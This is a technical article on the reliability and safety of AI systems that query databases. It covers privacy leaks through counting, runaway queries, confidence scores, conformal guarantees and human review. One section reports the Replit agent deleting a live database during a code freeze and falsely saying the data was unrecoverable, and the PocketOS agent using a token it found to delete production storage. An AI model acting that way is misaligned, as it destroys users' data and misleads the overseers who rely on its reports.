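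Counts can be just as revealing. Suppose a tool answers only with totals, and only one person joined the sales department in March. The question "How many people who joined sales in March earn more than $64,000?" returns 1 or 0. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so seven questions in all can narrow a salary between $0 and $128,000 to a $1,000 range. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) lists this kind of boundary testing among attacks on text-to-SQL systems, along with the comparison of totals that revealed one taxpayer's bill in the earlier example.

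A tool could refuse to give any total that covers fewer than ten people. That would stop the questions about March, but users could still compare totals for two large groups that differ by one person. Limiting users to a fixed set of statistics doesn't fully solve the problem either. *DeSIA* (2025) found that a few published totals can be enough to infer facts about individuals.

*Differential privacy* gives stronger protection by adding random noise, so that one person's data has little effect on any result. The noise also makes results less accurate. When Gavharov, Creutzburg and colleagues tested the method on security logs in *AI-Driven Cyber Threat Hunting Assistant*, their system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.90 with the least noise to 0.82 with the most. Noisy results may be acceptable for spotting trends, but not for identifying exactly which account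 an intruder used.

### Slow and expensive queries

A query can do harm without changing or revealing anything. Suppose a model forgets to say how two tables connect:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM logins, staff;
```

This query pairs every login attempt with every employee. With ten million attempts and 5,000 employees, the database has to count 50 billion pairs, and other people's queries slow down while it does. If the database runs on a cloud service that charges for computing time, the company also pays for the time the query uses.

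A time limit stops such a query after it has started:

```
ALTER ROLE query_bot SET statement_timeout = '30s';
```

postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL's settings, notes that there is no limit by default. When a request contains several statements, each one gets the full time. An agent can also use a lot of time without breaking the limit. If it runs 85 exploratory queries of 29 seconds each, it keeps the database busy for 41 minutes.

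Any user can change the time limit for their own connection, so a query that can include other commands can override it. Datadog Security Labs found that Anthropic's server reused connections, so one user could set the limit to a thousandth of a second and make other people's queries on that connection fail. A read-only account doesn't prevent this, because changing the setting doesn't require write permission.

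A row cap limits how much the database returns. *AgentNLQ* has an adjustable one, which also keeps huge results out of the model's prompt. But a cap doesn't necessarily reduce the database's work, since the query above counts 50 billion pairs and returns a single row. A cap can also cut off part of an answer. If a query lists accounts with suspicious logins for a script to lock, and the tool stops at 100 rows, the remaining accounts stay open. A tool that shows 100 rows can request 101 and warn the user that the list is incomplete if it receives them all.

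The database can also estimate how much work a query will take before running it. In PostgreSQL, putting `EXPLAIN` in front of a query shows this estimate and the execution plan. A program can refuse any query whose estimate is above a chosen limit, and mcp_ohmy_sql, an open-source MCP server, advertises a check for resource-intensive queries. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` is unsuitable for this purpose because it runs the query. The estimates can also be far off, particularly for joins, so a time limit is still necessary.

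For logs, a simple way to control cost is to require a time window. Gavharov and colleagues did this for Elasticsearch, a search system that many companies use to store logs. A query for failed logins might contain these two conditions:

```
{ "term":  { "result": "failure" } },
{ "range": { "login_time": { "gte": "now-24h" } } }
```

Without a time window, Elasticsearch might search years of logs, so the system rejects any query that lacks one. It also rejects queries that use a field that doesn't exist, treat a field as the wrong type, or would use too many computing resources. It then returns the error to the model so that the model can try again. In tests on 12 scenarios, 78% of queries passed the first time and 95% passed after two more attempts. The system declined to answer in 3% of cases.

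However, requiring a time window can lead the model to choose one without telling the analyst. If an analyst asks whether an account has ever logged in from a certain address, the model has to pick some period. If it picks the last 30 days and the login happened earlier, the answer will wrongly be no.

### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

Two widely reported deletions involved coding agents with wide access, which can do far more than write queries. In July 2025, Fortune reported that one of these agents, from the software company Replit, had deleted a customer's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though the customer, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

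The only safeguard was an instruction not to change anything, and the agent didn't follow it. The deletion would have failed if the agent's credentials had worked only on a separate development database, and Replit introduced this separation afterwards. A filter on the agent's SQL might not have prevented the deletion, because Kaya and colleagues attribute it to a deployment tool.

In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment. It searched for others and found an access token in an unrelated file. The founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage, according to a statement quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*. The agent used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Techzine reported that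 the backups were on the same volume.

The agent made the deletion through a command to the hosting company, Railway, without using SQL, so a read-only database account would not have prevented it. A token restricted to the test environment would have blocked the command. Railway offered such tokens, but Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, admits that the company didn't make the right choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while a command like the agent's took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to such commands.

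Railway also recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Another customer, docrocket-mad, asked Railway for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after an accidental SQL command removed the tables from a live database. The customer was told that Railway could do nothing without a backup, since the 48-hour delay applies only to deleting a whole volume.

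### A permitted query with the wrong answer

All these limits together would not stop the model from repeating the earlier mistake of counting failed logins since midnight instead of over the last 24 hours. The account has permission to read the table, and the checker finds a single SELECT statement with nothing forbidden in it. The query has a time window, finishes in milliseconds and returns one row, which contains the number 1 when the right answer is 3. Permissions can't block this query without also blocking the correct one, because both read the same columns of the same table.

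## Can the system tell which of its queries are wrong?

A system can only partly tell which of its queries are wrong. It can give each query a confidence score and decline to answer when the score is low, but in published tests these scores separate right queries from wrong ones only moderately well. Statistical methods can use the scores to promise a limit on the share of wrong answers. In one study, however, two systems with a promised limit of 10% gave wrong answers to 17% and 20% of questions, according to experts who checked them. A system can also work without scores by answering only the kinds of question that someone has prepared for and declining the rest.

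### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a low probability means that it could easily have written something else. Suppose a query for failed logins has 40 tokens. The model gives 39 of them a probability of 99%, but "failure" only 55%, because the request might also cover locked accounts. The geometric mean is still 97.6%, so the one doubtful choice barely lowers the average. Dave and colleagues describe a method that ignores formatting and gives more weight to joins and filters. Even that method can't flag the midnight filter if the model gives `CURRENT_DATE` a probability of 99%.

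Agreement among several queries can also serve as a score. In the earlier example of eight queries that counted failed logins, four returned the winning answer, so the score would be 4/8, or 50%. If all eight had started at midnight, the score would have been 100%.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared such scores on 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries and got 45% of them right. The paper rated each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

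| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| How many candidates return the same result | 0.613 |
| The model's stated confidence after revising its own query | 0.637 |
| Average token probability | 0.669 |
| How many candidates have identical SQL | 0.675 |
| Rating by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 |
| Combined ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o | 0.822 |

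Whether a query ran gave no indication of whether it was right. The model's stated confidence was nearly useless as a warning, because it reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of its revised queries, and fewer than half of them were right. Ratings by other models worked best, but given one right query and one wrong one, even the combined ratings would rank the wrong one higher almost one time in five.

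A company can also train a small checker on queries it has already marked right or wrong. Richardson's trained checkers reached 0.77 to 0.80 on databases from their training data but only about 0.66 on new ones, so they suit a company with one stable database better than a vendor with many customers.

### Signals from an agent's steps

An agent leaves a record of its work, including failed queries, error messages and empty results. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, built a system called Sentinel that reads this record. The agents answered questions about intensive care patients. In one case, an agent asked about a patient's current hospital stay returned a figure that also covered every earlier stay.

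Sentinel has two small classifiers. One estimates whether the database contains the answer, and the other estimates whether the agent's answer is correct. Sentinel can refuse the question before the agent starts, stop the agent partway, or withhold the finished answer.

How much the record helps depends on the agent. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model whose answers were right only 22% of the time, one step of the record raised the AUROC for correctness from 0.742 to 0.898. For GPT-4o, the full record raised it only to 0.762, from 0.705 with the question alone. Weak agents leave many visible errors, while GPT-4o's failures look much like its successes. Song and colleagues warn that the signal may fade as agents improve, which matters because all five agents they tested are well behind current ones.

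### How sure should a system be before it answers?

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, put a number *c* on that harm and score each response as follows:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database can answer the question | +1 | −*c* | 0 |
| The database can't answer it | not possible | −*c* | +1 |

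One of their unanswerable questions asks for the average attendance *capacity* of some shows. The database records only attendance, but a model averaged that column instead and returned 1326.4.

Suppose the database can answer the question and the system's query has a probability *p* of being right. Answering then earns 1 point with probability *p* and loses *c* points with probability 1 − *p*, while declining earns nothing:

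```
expected score if it answers:   p − c(1 − p)
expected score if it declines:  0

answering pays when   p − c(1 − p) > 0
                      p(1 + c) > c
                      p > c / (1 + c)
```

If *c* is 10, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 10/11, or 90.9%. At 90%, the expected score is 0.90 − 10 × 0.10 = −0.10, so declining is slightly better. At 95%, the expected score is +0.45. A system that answers every question and gets 82% right, like the leader on BIRD, would gain 82 points per 100 questions and lose 180, for a net score of −98.

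The threshold rises a little if the question may be unanswerable, because declining might then earn a point. Song and colleagues put it at (*c* + *ε*)/(1 + *c*), where *ε* is the probability that the database lacks the answer. For *c* = 10 and *ε* = 5%, the threshold is 91.4%. Neither formula includes the option of asking a person to check the query, which takes that person's time.

Lee and colleagues tested 14 systems on four sets of questions, half of them unanswerable, so a system that declined everything would score 50%. With *c* = 10, only two systems beat that score, each on just one set, and one of the two had answered a single question. These were models from 2024 and earlier, but Sentinel had similar trouble in 2026. The table shows its average score per question with GPT-4o as the agent:

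| Cost of a wrong answer | Required chance of being right | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with Sentinel | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.08 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Sentinel is useful at the lowest penalty for wrong answers, where it cuts the share of questions answered from 84% to 55% and raises the share of answers that are right from 54% to 69%. At the highest penalty, its estimate passed 90% for only three of 2,101 questions, so it declined almost everything. That prevents a great deal of harm, but a hospital would have little reason to install a system that answers so few questions.

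The threshold rule also assumes that the score is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the queries with a score of 90% are right. Sentinel's raw scores were not calibrated. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, answers that scored above 90% were right only 71% of the time. Song and colleagues corrected the scores using a separate set of 2,160 questions with known answers.

These results come from one hospital database, and GPT-4o-mini graded any answer that did not exactly match the reference. In a check of 100 such answers, its grade differed from the human raters' in about a quarter of the cases where the raters agreed with each other. The unanswerable questions were also easy to recognise because they followed a few short templates.

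### Turning a score into a promise

*Conformal risk control* chooses a threshold with a mathematical guarantee and works with any score, calibrated or not. For text-to-SQL it has five steps:

1. Collect questions like those that users will ask, with known right answers.
2. Have the system answer each one, and record its score and whether the answer was right.
3. For each possible threshold, count the questions that the system would answer wrongly. A declined question counts as no error.
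4. Add one to that count, in case the next question gets a wrong answer, and divide by the number of questions plus one.
5. Use the lowest threshold that keeps this fraction within the target.

Suppose a company has 99 test questions and wants wrong answers to at most 10% of questions. With invented numbers, the thresholds might compare like this:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | (Wrong + 1) / 100 |
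|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 17 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 78 | 12 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 66 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 4 | 5% |

The company would choose 0.8. If future questions come from the same source as the test questions, the chance that a question gets a wrong answer is then at most 10%. This limit applies to the average over all the sets of test questions the company might have collected, so the threshold from any one set may do somewhat worse.

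A user who has just received an answer needs to know the error rate among answers, which is 13.6% at this threshold (nine wrong out of 66). The promise covers wrong answers as a share of *all* questions, which is smaller because it includes the 33 questions the system declined.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that controlling the error rate among answers needs a different calculation. Conformal risk control depends on the fact that a higher threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers, but a higher threshold can increase the error rate among answers. For example, if nine of 66 answers were wrong (13.6%) and a slightly higher threshold removed six right answers and no wrong ones, nine of the remaining 60 would be wrong (15%).

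### How many questions must it decline?

Take a system that gets 20% of its answers wrong and a target of 5%. Even a perfect detector, which declines only questions the system would get wrong, has to decline some minimum number. For 100 questions, call that number *d*:

```
wrong answers as a share of all questions:
  (20 − d) / 100 ≤ 0.05          so  d ≥ 15

error rate among answered questions:
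  (20 − d) / (100 − d) ≤ 0.05    so  d ≥ 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8
```

The system must therefore decline at least 15% of questions to meet the target for all questions, and at least 15.8% to meet it for the answers that users see. The larger figure is (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*), where *μ* is the base error rate and *α* is the target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee the target while declining less than this.

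The two targets are nearly the same for a perfect detector but very different for a bad one. If a system with a 20% error rate declined 75 of 100 questions at random, it would answer 25 and get about five wrong. That meets the target of 5% of all questions, but 20% of the system's answers would still be wrong.

Real scores fall between these extremes. Using two models' combined ratings, Richardson's system declined 73% of questions to reach an error rate of 24% on the rest. A perfect detector could have reached the same rate by declining about 41%.

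### The promise of 10% that experts measured at 17% and 20%

The guarantee also depends on who or what marks the test answers right or wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested this on 508 questions with four models specialised in SQL. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system answered with the most common result and used that result's share of the queries as its score. The researchers used conformal risk control on a random half of the questions to set a score threshold for at most 10% wrong answers, then measured the result on the other half. They did this for 200 random splits.

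The systems' own labels came from comparing results on a single database, a test that wrong queries can pass by luck. Liu and colleagues then applied a stricter test with 651 additional databases, 24 to 59 per schema. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference on every additional database for its schema. The rate of wrong answers was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher by this test than by the systems' own labels.

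The stricter test still relies on the reference query, so two SQL experts judged the answers of two of the models directly. They had to run each query, and they saw neither the reference query, the score, nor the verdict of either test. They judged 1,028 answers and agreed on right or wrong for 97.9% of them. The table shows wrong answers as a share of all questions:

| Who or what decided | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
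|---|---|---|
| Promised limit | 10% | 10% |
| One database, as in calibration | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| The two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The procedure met its target almost exactly when measured against its own labels, but it failed by the experts' standard because the labels it learned from were often wrong. On answers where the experts agreed with each other, the labels from one database matched their verdict only about 80% of the time.

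Some of the faults are in the reference queries. One question asks for the weight of the youngest dog, but its reference query picks the youngest pet of any kind. A model that makes the same mistake therefore passes, as also happens on BIRD. From a separate check by two other experts, Liu and colleagues estimated that 17.5% of the 508 questions had a faulty reference query.

Such faults explain why the stricter test was not safer. Experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed on every database, and only about 37% of those that failed. The stricter test's figure was therefore too low for XiYan-32B and too high for Kwai-32B.

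The same database also made the confidence score look better than it was, because it was used both to check whether queries agreed with each other and to grade their answers. Under that grading, agreement had an AUROC of 0.85 for Kwai-32B and 0.67 for XiYan-32B. Against the experts' verdicts, the figures fell to 0.63 and 0.56, the latter close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The experts judged only one set of generated queries from each of two models, out of four, and both models belong to the same family. Liu and colleagues also decided after the study had begun to compare the promise with the experts' verdicts. But they tried nine ways of handling disagreements and unclear questions, and the experts' figure was at least six points higher than the system's own each time.

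Anyone offered such a guarantee should therefore ask how the vendor decided which test answers were wrong. If the labels came from a public benchmark, the promised 10% refers to agreement with that benchmark. A company can get better labels by having its own analysts label its users' questions without seeing the scores.

It can then test the promise on new questions, and a gap as large as the one in this study would show up quickly. If the true error rate were 10%, a random sample of 100 questions would contain 20 or more wrong answers only about once in 500 tries. The analysts need to check the answers that look right as well as those a test has flagged, because many of the study's errors were in answers that had passed.

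### Declining by design

Wu's design, in which ordinary code writes the query, avoids scores altogether. It divides the work before the reply into four roles:

| Role | What it does with "failed logins" | May a model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Records that the request is about failures and leaves the period blank | Yes |
| Elicitor | Asks for the missing period | Yes |
| Grounder | Matches the completed request to a prepared question type, or reports that none fits | No |
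| Compiler | Turns the matched question into a query, always the same one for the same question | No |

Before the compiler runs, the user has to confirm a restated question, such as "How many login attempts failed in the last 24 hours, not counting attempts on locked accounts?" Even a user who can't read SQL can notice from this that the system has left out attempts on locked accounts.

But the restatement has to include the point that matters. According to Wu, people reading financial reports often dispute the accounting basis of a figure rather than the figure itself. A confirmation that omits the basis is worse than none, because it gives false assurance.

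A fixed list of question types can also expose requests that have no single right answer. In Wu's example, a user asks for phone sales in two classes of store, and some stores belong to both. Adding the two totals would count sales at those stores twice. The system has no question type that covers both classes, so it prompts the user to ask about each class separately. A model that wrote SQL freely would probably return a plausible total instead.

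This design can answer only the question types that someone who knows the data has prepared, by deciding which table each one uses, at what level of detail, and how to add up the rows. Wu's system had a few thousand question types. The first few hundred covered most of what people asked, but the system refused any question outside the list and suggested similar ones it could answer. Wu recommends the design only if users can't check the query, their questions repeat, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. An analyst who reads SQL and asks new questions all day is better off with a model that writes queries freely.

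Some wrong answers can still get through. A user may confirm without reading, and a mistake in a question type gives every user who asks that question the same wrong answer.

It is also unclear how well the design works in practice. Wu publishes no accuracy or usage figures from the system's two years in production, and the team never measured how often it answered directly, asked for details or declined. No one has tested the main claim, that users notice more of the errors with this design. The company eventually moved to an agent that looks up names and dates with tools and writes its own SQL. The agent still left the arithmetic to the database, but it could write different queries for the same question.

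### Approved definitions

A company can keep some of this control and still let the model write the SQL. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives the model a set of approved business measures, each with a formula, a level of detail and a list of required filters. At a chain of car dealerships, for example, revenue from customer-paid service must exclude warranty work, and a count of repair orders must not count each line of an order separately.

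Before any query runs, code checks it for unapproved formulas and joins, missing filters, and data the user isn't allowed to see. If a check fails, the model gets a list of the problems and up to three chances to fix the query or decline.

On 100 questions about invented dealership data, GROUND was the only one of four systems with no violations in any of the six categories measured. A version with the same definitions but no access rules or checks showed users other people's data on 35% to 47% of questions. GROUND used about five times as many tokens as a system that received only the schema.

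GROUND's score of zero is less impressive than it looks, because the same checks both correct its queries and score them. Pillai's second test, on real vehicle-safety data with handwritten reference queries, partly addresses this problem and gave similar results.

The required filters and access limits held with all four models that Pillai tried. But even the strongest model sometimes failed to decline requests for undefined measures or to ask about unclear requests, and weaker models still gave less accurate results. A query can also pass every check and be wrong. For example, one check rejects a query about a period only if it has no date filter, so it would accept a filter that starts at midnight even when the period should start at another time.

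### Scores or fixed rules?

| | Confidence threshold | Wu's fixed question types | GROUND's approved definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Almost any question, if the score is high enough | Only prepared question types | Questions that use approved measures |
| What is guaranteed | With conformal risk control, an average limit on answers *labelled* wrong | The same confirmed question always produces the same query | Queries that run have passed the checks for required filters and access limits |
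| Calibration data | Needed, and needed again if the questions or the data change | None | None |
| Errors that remain | Wrong queries with high scores | Faulty question types and careless confirmations | Wrong queries that pass the checks |

The designs without calibration data still depend on human judgement. Someone has to define each question type or measure correctly, but they can do so once and have a colleague review it. Setting a confidence threshold requires people to judge hundreds of test answers, and an error in any of those judgements shifts the threshold without any visible sign.

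Wu suggests combining the approaches, with fixed code answering every request that matches a prepared question and an agent trying the rest, declining to answer when its confidence is low. Requests would be routed by whether they matched, so a badly calibrated confidence score couldn't send a routine question to the agent. Users would then see some numbers that are more reliable than others in the same chat window, and Wu leaves open how to show them the difference.

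## Do people, or other models, catch wrong queries on review?

People and models both miss many wrong queries on review. Here, *review* means that a person or a second model judges whether to run a query or use its result. In one small test, students who knew SQL caught 4 of 11 errors when they saw the whole query, but 10 of 11 when software had split it into short steps. In two recent tests, models that read whole queries caught only about a quarter of the errors.

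### Splitting a query into blocks

A reviewer rarely has a reference query for comparison, because a user who had one wouldn't need the model. The reviewer has to read the model's query and decide whether it answers the question, which is hard when it contains many joins, filters and calculations. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027) presents DecoVal, a system that splits a query into smaller queries, called *blocks*, for the reviewer to check one at a time.

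Their main example asks for the average yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts. An order is small if its quantity is below 20% of the average for the same part. In simplified form, the query is:

```
SELECT SUM(l.price) / 7 AS yearly_revenue
FROM part p
JOIN lineitem l ON l.part_id = p.part_id
WHERE p.brand = 'Brand#23'
  AND p.container = 'MED BOX'
  AND l.quantity < (SELECT 0.2 * AVG(li.quantity)
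                    FROM lineitem li
                    WHERE li.part_id = p.part_id);
```

The `lineitem` table has one row for each part in an order, and the data covers seven years. The query in parentheses calculates the threshold for a small order. Its last line restricts the average to one part.

If the model leaves out that last line, the query still runs, but it compares every order with 20% of the average for all parts. If half the orders are for screws, averaging 1,000 per order, and half are for engines, averaging 10, the thresholds should be 200 screws and two engines. The faulty query uses 101 for both, so almost every engine order counts as small. Someone who reads the whole query sees a comparison with 20% of an average, which looks right.

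DecoVal splits the query into four blocks and gives the reviewer a requirement for each:

| Block | What it should return |
|---|---|
| 1 | Parts with the right brand and container |
| 2 | For a given part, 20% of its average quantity |
| 3 | Orders for parts from block 1 that are below the threshold from block 2 |
| 4 | Yearly revenue from the orders in block 3 |

For the faulty query, the SQL for block 2 would be:

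```
SELECT 0.2 * AVG(li.quantity)
FROM lineitem li;
```

The requirement refers to "a given part", but the SQL doesn't mention one, so the error is much easier to see.

Ordinary code splits the query into blocks, using rules that preserve the query's result, because a language model might change the query unnoticed. A language model then writes the requirement for each block from the user's question and the SQL of any blocks that use that block's result. It doesn't see the block's own SQL. If it did, it might describe block 2 as "20% of the average quantity", which would match the faulty SQL.

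Smaller blocks are easier to judge, but each extra block is another chance to make a mistake. If a reviewer judges block *i* correctly with probability *f*ᵢ, and the judgements are independent, then:

```
chance of a correct verdict on the query  ≥  f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ
```

If a reviewer has a 95% chance of judging each block correctly, the chance of judging all of them correctly is 81% with four blocks and 60% with ten. DecoVal estimates how hard each possible block would be to judge from features such as its number of joins. It then searches for the split with the highest product of these chances, minus a small penalty for each block. The estimates are based on earlier research on SQL errors and the researchers' judgement, so they may not suit a particular reviewer.

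### How many errors did the students catch?

Zhang and colleagues invited 218 students who had taken a database course, and 20 volunteered. Each reviewed one whole query and one split query about university enrolments, without help from a language model. One of the wrong queries lacked a filter on the term, and another used `LIMIT 1`, which dropped subjects that tied for the highest enrolment. A third tested its conditions in an order that prevented any subject from being labelled "high enrolment", and a fourth rounded an average down. The researchers excluded two correct queries that too few students had reviewed, which left 17 reviews of each kind:

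| | Whole query | Split query |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries rejected | 4 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Correct queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Median time on a wrong query | 8.1 minutes | 15.5 minutes |
| Median time on a correct query | 15.8 minutes | 11.8 minutes |

In nine of the ten rejections of split queries, the student identified the faulty block or one that used its result. Students probably took longer on wrong queries because the study required them to judge the remaining blocks even after they found an error, whereas a real reviewer could stop there.

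Splitting probably does improve the catch rate, since a gap as large as 4 versus 10 would occur in only about 2% of such studies if it made no difference, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. With 11 reviews per format, the true catch rate could be from 11% to 69% for whole queries and from 59% to nearly 100% for split ones. Each format also had only six reviews of correct queries, so reviewers of split queries might wrongly reject up to about 40% of correct ones.

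The conditions also favoured the reviewers. The researchers had given the columns clear names and reworded the questions so that each had only one correct reading. Students who volunteer to review SQL may also be better at it than those who don't, and the study covered only four different errors. It therefore doesn't show how well an analyst would catch errors when the request is vague and a column has a name like `ACCT_BAL_AMT_USD`.

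### Checking while trying to get an answer

Most users review a query as a step toward getting an answer, not as an assigned task. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, studied 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten wrote queries by hand, and ten used a commercial system that generated queries with GPT-4o and let users edit them. Each person attempted the same 12 BIRD questions, with hints about which columns to use.

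People who used the generator took 31% less time per query than those who wrote their own SQL, but they got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64%. With so few people, the accuracy gap could be due to chance. Excluding one person whose system kept timing out narrows it from 18 points to 14. Both groups produced between four and five correct answers per hour.

Eleven people made usable recordings of themselves thinking aloud, four with the generator and seven without. Those who wrote their own SQL usually explored the tables first, while those with the generator left much of that work to the model and spent more of their effort checking its query. Participants' satisfaction poorly predicted whether they were right. In the generator group, 10 of the 23 tasks in which someone expressed satisfaction ended with a wrong answer. People who wrote their own SQL were right about two-thirds of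 the time whether or not they expressed satisfaction. Confusion predicted errors better, since people in both groups were right less often when they expressed it.

One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the generator submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in a name, so it also counted authors such as Douglas Adams. The query returned 39 instead of 21, an error that isn't apparent from the count alone.

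The study can't show how many of the model's errors people caught, because the system recorded only the final query. A correct final query might have been right from the start or fixed by the user, and a wrong one might contain an error the user missed or one the user introduced. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose planting known errors in future studies and counting how many of them users catch.

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people complex queries and told them that each contained an error. Participants could use ChatGPT for most of the tasks. They completed 32 of 43 attempts with its help, and 23 of the completed solutions were correct. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes per task understanding the query and 1.3 minutes verifying a solution, and in 29% of all attempts they never reached verification. When they verified a solution,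 most traced the SQL clause by clause and ran it to see whether the output looked right. Only three people checked individual rows against the request.

GPT-5.4, one of the ChatGPT models, fixed 90% to 100% of these queries in separate tests without a person. The participants did worse partly because they didn't always ask it for a solution and often gave it too little information. More than half of their prompts about SQL included neither the task description nor the schema. Some participants deliberately withheld information because they wanted a hint or to stay in control. A reviewer who asks a model whether a query is right without including the original request can't expect a useful answer.

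### Do explanations help?

Evidence is mixed on whether explaining queries in English, as many products do, helps people who can't read SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng summarise a 2024 study by Ning and colleagues in which participants tried to repair queries written by a model. Some had a step-by-step explanation, a diagram or a chatbot, while others just edited the SQL. None of the aids significantly improved accuracy or speed overall. People preferred the step-by-step explanation, and those with less SQL experience found it more useful. The chatbot was the least popular and often introduced new errors.

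Users did better with SQLucid, a system Tian and colleagues presented in 2024. It highlights the data behind each step of its explanation and lets the user edit a step directly. In a study, 30 people completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% and 56% with two older systems. The gap between beginners and experts also narrowed. Users' confidence rose to 6.4 out of 7, but their accuracy rose too, so they had better reason to be confident than the satisfied participants in the GPT-4o study.

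The two results aren't directly comparable, because the SQLucid study compared it with other explanation tools, while Ning and colleagues compared their tools with plain editing. Ning and colleagues also used harder errors, and their tools gave people little help in checking a repair. An explanation seems to help most when the user can compare each step with data. In the Adam example, "count authors whose name contains Adam" sounds fine, but a list that includes Douglas Adams would reveal the problem. Li and Jagadish's earlier study of NaLIR also suggests that people who don't know SQL need this kind of help.

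### Approving one command after another

Agents can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also tested whether people would notice a dangerous command.

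A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them it was about approvals. At one point in each session, the approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which uses a model to classify each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The check allowed six of the 143 commands that testers refused.

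People also became less careful as they approved more requests. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The share that the automated check blocked stayed the same throughout.

These were coding commands in a test environment rather than database queries, and the testers had none of their own data at risk. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to make the automated check the default in its product. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

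The check's task was also easier than reviewing a query for correctness. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it might well block a `DELETE` that nobody asked for. The midnight filter does nothing dangerous, so this kind of check would probably not block it.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, a higher rate than for single commands. They may read plans more carefully because plans appear less often and describe the work as a whole. But plans also give users more to disagree with, such as the order of the work, so the higher rate doesn't prove that users catch more errors.

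*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that habitual approval, or "approval fatigue", is largely a design problem. Agents produce more information than people can follow, and users must supervise them while doing their own work. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. A reviewer could counter this by writing down a rough expected answer before looking at the result.

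Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to supervise it, an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Analysts who stop writing SQL may gradually get worse at reading it. But the evidence that AI agents have this effect is still early and comes mostly from other kinds of work.

### Models as reviewers

A model doesn't get tired and can review every query. Alrashed and colleagues compared three ways to use one, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

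- In *direct critique*, the model reads the request and the query and judges whether they match.
- In a *round trip*, the model translates the query back into a question without seeing the original request, then compares the two questions.
- In *synthetic execution*, the model invents a small database and works out the right answer for it. The query then runs on that database, and the reviewer rejects it if the result differs.

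A user might ask how many logins failed in the last 24 hours and get a query that counts failures since midnight. Translating the query back into plain language might produce "How many logins have failed today?", which differs from the request. Running the query on an invented table would also expose the error if the table included a failure from late yesterday evening.

Zhang and colleagues tested similar methods on 305 longer queries, 243 of them wrong, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer. The table shows the share of wrong queries that each method caught, followed by the share of correct queries that it rejected:

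| Method | Alrashed and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique of the whole query | 23% caught, 6% rejected | 25% caught, 10% rejected |
| Round trip | 34% caught, 16% rejected | 18% caught, 5% rejected |
| Synthetic execution | 41% caught, 17% rejected | 77% caught, 53% rejected |
| DecoVal's blocks | not tested | 40% caught, 13% rejected |
| Synthetic execution on DecoVal's blocks | not tested | 91% caught, 74% rejected |

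The last method catches nearly every error but also rejects three-quarters of the correct queries. Both studies also counted some correct verdicts as mistakes because some reference queries were wrong. After checking a sample by hand, Alrashed and colleagues estimated that synthetic execution actually catches about 59% of errors and wrongly rejects about 4% of correct queries.

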